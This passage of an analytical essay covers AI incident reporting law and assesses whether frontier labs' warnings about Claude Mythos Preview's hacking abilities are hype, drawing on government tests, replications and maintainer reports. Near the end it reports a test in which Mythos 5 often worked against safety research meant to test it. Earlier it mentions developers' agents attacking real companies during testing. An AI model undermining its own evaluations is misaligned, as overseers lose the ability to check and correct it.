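The Act has a separate exclusion for research and testing before release, which does not extend to testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, so a court could find that the exclusion still applies here, because neither developer meant to test its agents on the real companies they attacked. That would be an odd result, since a company that planned a test on real systems would have to follow the rules while one that attacked them by accident would not. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had already argued that the Act's exceptions are in many cases a poor fit for how AI researchers work.

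If the exemption applies, European law will regulate models least while developers are testing them without their usual safeguards. The public will then depend on companies choosing to report what happened.

### Whether candour invites penalties

OpenAI and Anthropic now face possible fines over incidents they disclosed themselves. Another company that sees this might decide not to disclose its next incident.

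As a hypothetical example, suppose a company expects a €100 million fine if it reports an incident. If it stays silent, it has a 10% chance of being found out and fined €500 million. The expected fine for silence is therefore €50 million, so a company that cared only about fines would not report. The regulator could make reporting cheaper than silence by cutting the fine for companies that report to below €50 million, or by raising the chance of discovery above 20%.

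Mandatory reporting is meant to get developers to disclose problems by making failure to report itself a violation. California's SB 53 also protects employees who assess serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities, which should make a developer's failure to report more likely to be discovered. Keeping reports confidential makes reporting less embarrassing. But the fine for failing to report can't exceed $1 million, at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so the fine alone will not persuade developers to report.

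The protection for good faith is also limited. Under both state laws, a false statement about catastrophic risk is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. That would probably cover an honest early account that later proves wrong, such as Anthropic's in July. It does not protect a developer whose truthful report reveals that it ignored its own framework. No AI law discussed here offers an equivalent to the protection in American aviation, where pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty.

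There is little evidence on whether enforcement silences companies. Anthropic published its harsher account and the fourth incident in September, after the Commission had gained the power to impose fines, and promised to publish such findings regularly. This is slight evidence that it doesn't. OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face could also have revealed the break-in. Companies' behavior after a fine would be a better test, but nobody would be able to count the incidents they kept to themselves.

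No one has shown that mandatory reporting works better, either. California's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027, and New York's from January 2028. Both will describe incidents only in anonymised, aggregated form, although New York's must also include anything else its office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. A low number of reported incidents could mean that few occurred, that few met the narrow definition, or that developers failed to report them.

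## The charge that risk publications are marketing or lobbying

European regulators treated the companies' disclosures as possible evidence of wrongdoing. Other readers suspected the companies of advertising, or of lobbying for rules that suited them. These suspicions include at least four separate accusations, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

### Four accusations

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport raises the charge that warnings about a model's dangers serve to advertise its capabilities. He suggests that Mythos Preview may be little more than Claude Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks, and he wants readers to discount almost everything AI companies claim until someone has verified it.

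Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, has accused companies of using warnings to burden rivals with regulation. After Anthropic published its espionage report in 2025, LeCun told a worried US senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks talk of dramatic risks distracts from present harms. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), she objects that people are discussing existential risk again while armies already use AI systems to kill.

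Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* complains that nobody can check Anthropic's claims. It credits Anthropic with trying to act responsibly, but calls the company's evidence "a highlight reel" that omits how often the model raised false alarms.

| Accusation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger advertises capability | Outside tests find little improvement | Outside tests find a large improvement |
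| Warnings burden rivals | The company backs rules that cost rivals more than itself | It backs rules that fall mainly on itself |
| Dramatic risks distract | Attention, money or laws move away from present harms | Present harms get as much attention as before, or more |
| Nobody can check | The important results stay private | Outsiders get the evidence and can say it is wrong |

Tests of a model can show whether its maker exaggerated, but not whether the maker was advertising, because accurate claims can also be advertisements. Mythos Preview is the best case to examine because many outsiders have tested it or dealt with its findings.

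### The AI Security Institute's tests

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

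The harder tests simulate a whole attack. "The Last Ones" is a mock company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts rather than the control systems.

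Both simulations were easier than many real targets. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model started with access to the network and was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. The New York Times column that Newport criticises made a much stronger claim when it warned that general release would let every criminal hack any major infrastructure system.

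In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models could show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had finished that simulation before.

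The institute also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than that trend predicted. The institute can't say exactly how much better, because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

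*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known flaws. On this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (likely range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the scores came from the developers' own tests. Epoch AI also found that critics and defenders had partly been talking about different things. Some comparisons in which the two models looked equal had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

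Newport mainly cited a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on a single benchmark, which he called solid incremental progress. That rise also means the model failed about half as often as its predecessor. Given the later results, his suggestion that Anthropic had merely tuned an old model no longer looks plausible, at least for writing exploits.

### The Firefox test

The announcement's best-known result, 181 working Firefox exploits compared with two from Opus 4.6, is easy to misread. Philo Groves, whom Newport cites, objected that the test required common security features to be switched off and relied on flaws that Opus had already found.

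Both points are correct, and Anthropic had disclosed them. In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues explain that the exploits attacked a mock-up of one part of the browser, without its "process sandbox". The sandbox confines the code that runs a web page, so in a real browser, an attacker using any of the 181 successful exploits would still have to break out of the sandbox to reach the rest of the computer.

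The comparison is still informative, because both models faced the same conditions. But a footnote was a poor place for the caveat, because the main text says that all the exploits it discusses worked with every defence enabled, which is not true of this test. Even the Schneier on Security essay described the results as "usable attacks" built from flaws that Mythos Preview had found itself. Carlini and colleagues also reported separate exploits that did escape browser sandboxes, but in April they could support that claim only with cryptographic commitments.

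### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Within two days of the announcement, the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could reproduce much of the published analysis. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, gave eight models the function containing a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and explained where its input came from. All eight spotted the flaw, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text). A subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD, was much harder to identify. One small model identified the whole problem, while another labeled the code sound.

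The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a similar study by Vidoc Security, which used larger models that were already public. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD finding in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 in none.

Fort's first experiment shows that small models can recognise a flaw in code already singled out for them. Finding a flaw unaided is harder, because nearly all the code in a large program is sound and a useful model has to identify it as sound. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the unaided search to finding a needle in a haystack, rather than telling a needle from a single straw.

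After a critic raised the problem, Fort gave six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model reported a flaw that wasn't there. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which are flawed, and a model catches all ten but also flags two-thirds of the sound ones. The user would have to find the ten real flaws among 6,660 false alarms. The false alarm rate is probably lower for ordinary code, since a repaired function still looks much like a flawed one. But even a 5% rate would produce about 500 false alarms.

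Fort then tried the harder task. *System Over Model* describes a simple program that ran one of OpenAI's cheapest models on every file in the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 in all. Hundreds of possible flaws survived the program's own checks. Reviewers with AI assistants then examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked candidates and found several real bugs, one of which a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed by the time Fort wrote. The computing for this and his other experiments that weekend cost less than $100, not counting the reviewers' time.

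This is much better evidence that people can find serious bugs without Mythos Preview, but it doesn't quite replicate Anthropic's result. Fort tested the showcase flaw separately, on only the file that contained it. Six models detected it in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file only once, so the extra checks clearly helped. He doesn't say where the flaw would have ranked among the hundreds of candidates from a full scan, and a reviewer who stopped after 40 might never have reached it. In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside tester ran Fort's program on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, although a second run cast doubt on that result.

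AISLE competes with Anthropic at finding flaws, so it benefits from Fort's conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE does have a record of finding them. By its own count, FreeBSD's official security notices from that period credited three flaws to AISLE and three to Carlini "using Claude".

None of the small models reproduced the hardest step of Anthropic's FreeBSD exploit, and Fort accepts that Mythos Preview stands out there. His results also partly agree with Anthropic's own account, in which Carlini and colleagues wrote that the publicly available Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. The replications weaken the impression that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws, but it still has an advantage in exploiting them.

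### What maintainers found

A program's maintainers can judge a reported flaw without trusting Anthropic or AISLE. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) called the total "an extraordinary number".

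Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The rise from 22 bugs to 271 also reflects more than the model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes AI bug reports from only months earlier as mostly "unwanted slop". PPC Land attributes much of the change to software that lets a model run the code and discard any bug it can't reproduce, which supports Fort's point about the surrounding system.

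Daniel Stenberg had a very different experience. He leads development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes a report that someone else had produced for him with the model. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

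He points out that his evidence covers one unusually well-tested program. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He also praised the report's descriptions of about twenty other bugs and thinks modern AI tools are much better than older ones at finding flaws.

Epoch AI suggests that those earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found in curl. But in October, Stenberg (2026) announced that the next version would fix 22 more vulnerabilities. One was rated high, a level the project had used only twice since 2021. He didn't say who or what had found them, and some may be in newer code. If many were already there in May, the Mythos Preview scan missed them.

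The number of flaws found also depends on how much people spend looking for them. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Anthropic was giving organisations free use of the model during those months, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. There is therefore good evidence of a leap in exploiting flaws, but the evidence of a leap in finding them is uncertain.

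### Checking, regulation and distraction

Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about false alarms. By November, outside firms had confirmed about 94% of the candidate flaws they had reviewed. But Anthropic pays those firms. Claude also normally screens the candidates first, so the figure doesn't describe the model's unfiltered output, the subject of the essay's question. The complaint applies even more to the espionage report, because Anthropic left out the indicators that defenders could have checked.

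The problem extends to system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on private testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and thought Anthropic disclosed more in some respects.

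The regulation charge is harder to test with a publication because it concerns what a company asks for afterwards. Laws like California's put most of their duties on large developers and spare small rivals. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for independent testing of powerful models before release. If such a rule applied to everyone, its fixed costs would burden small companies most. The rule could also be hard on open-weight developers, who can't withdraw a released model.

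ABC News also reports a different suspicion, that the companies want to set the terms of their own oversight. A company with that aim would want lenient rules, whereas one that wanted to hurt its rivals might want strict ones. The wording of the bills a company supports would be better evidence of its aim than how alarming its reports are. Anthropic says it has been calling for regulation for several years, which shows that its position has been consistent but not whom the rules would burden.

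The distraction charge is weak against Mythos Preview, which drew attention to flaws in software that people already use. It fits warnings about human extinction better. California's narrow definition of catastrophic risk also gives the charge some support, since it leaves out present harms such as bias, but legislators might not have dealt with those harms even without warnings about catastrophes. AI companies' reports on fraud and surveillance weaken the charge because they address present harms.

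### Scott Alexander's defence

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". He argues first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, both began warning the public in 2023. Several employees have given up valuable shares, or risked losing them, to leave and speak out.

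Alexander also shows that company leaders had these fears before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei took part in a long discussion of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In a 2017 interview, while he worked at OpenAI, he worried that developers would race each other and neglect safety.

This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, and it makes a deliberate plot unlikely. But most of the critics' arguments don't depend on one. Neither Amodei's fears in 2013 nor a survey about extinction has any bearing on whether a model in 2026 could break into Firefox. A company can also choose which of its sincere beliefs to publicise, and when. The September warnings came shortly before US elections, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

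Shoker objects to the effect of the warnings, which could crowd out other subjects even if everyone who issued them was sincere. People within a company also have different aims. Alexander himself quotes a former OpenAI adviser who had proposed cooperation between AI developers. The adviser said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

### Why motive doesn't settle the question

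A sincere warning can be profitable because the ability that frightens the public may impress customers. A bank that reads about Mythos Preview's discoveries may want to use the model to check its own software. Restricting access can also suit the developer. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. That may have been one reason for the restriction, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous.

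Critics have financial interests too. When LeCun attacked the espionage report, he worked for Meta, which had released open-weight models, and he now runs his own AI company. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would refute his claim as well as Anthropic's.

A commercial motive makes a company's announcement of danger weaker evidence on its own. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a company with nothing to gain would announce a danger 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not. Its announcement would raise the chance that the danger is real to 75%. If the prospect of sales increased the rate of false announcements from 30% to 80%, the chance would rise only to 53%. Readers would then learn almost nothing from the announcement and would need evidence from somebody else.

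### What makes a warning credible

Outside tests are the most useful evidence, especially if the tester chooses the tasks and can publish failures. The AI Security Institute chose its own tasks and reported that Mythos Preview had not finished one of them, Cooling Tower. It also said what its simulations left out, so readers could see how far the results applied.

Predictions help answer this charge if events could prove them wrong. Carlini and colleagues estimated in April that, if their early results held, Mythos Preview had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. Maintainers have since rated flaws much less severely than Claude did, so the estimate was probably too high. The prediction that similar models would become widely available was more accurate, since Anthropic released one to the public two months later. The forecast that defenders will benefit more in the long run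 has no date, so it is hard to prove wrong.

Results that hurt the publisher are also good evidence against the charge, but admitting that a model is dangerous may not hurt a company if danger attracts customers. Results that would put customers off are more convincing. For example, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had failed to exploit any of the remotely triggerable flaws it found in the Linux kernel, even after several thousand scans, a failure that an advertisement would probably have left out.

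The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contained a more damaging result. In a test by the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. Simula's researchers complained that Anthropic had published this result quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.
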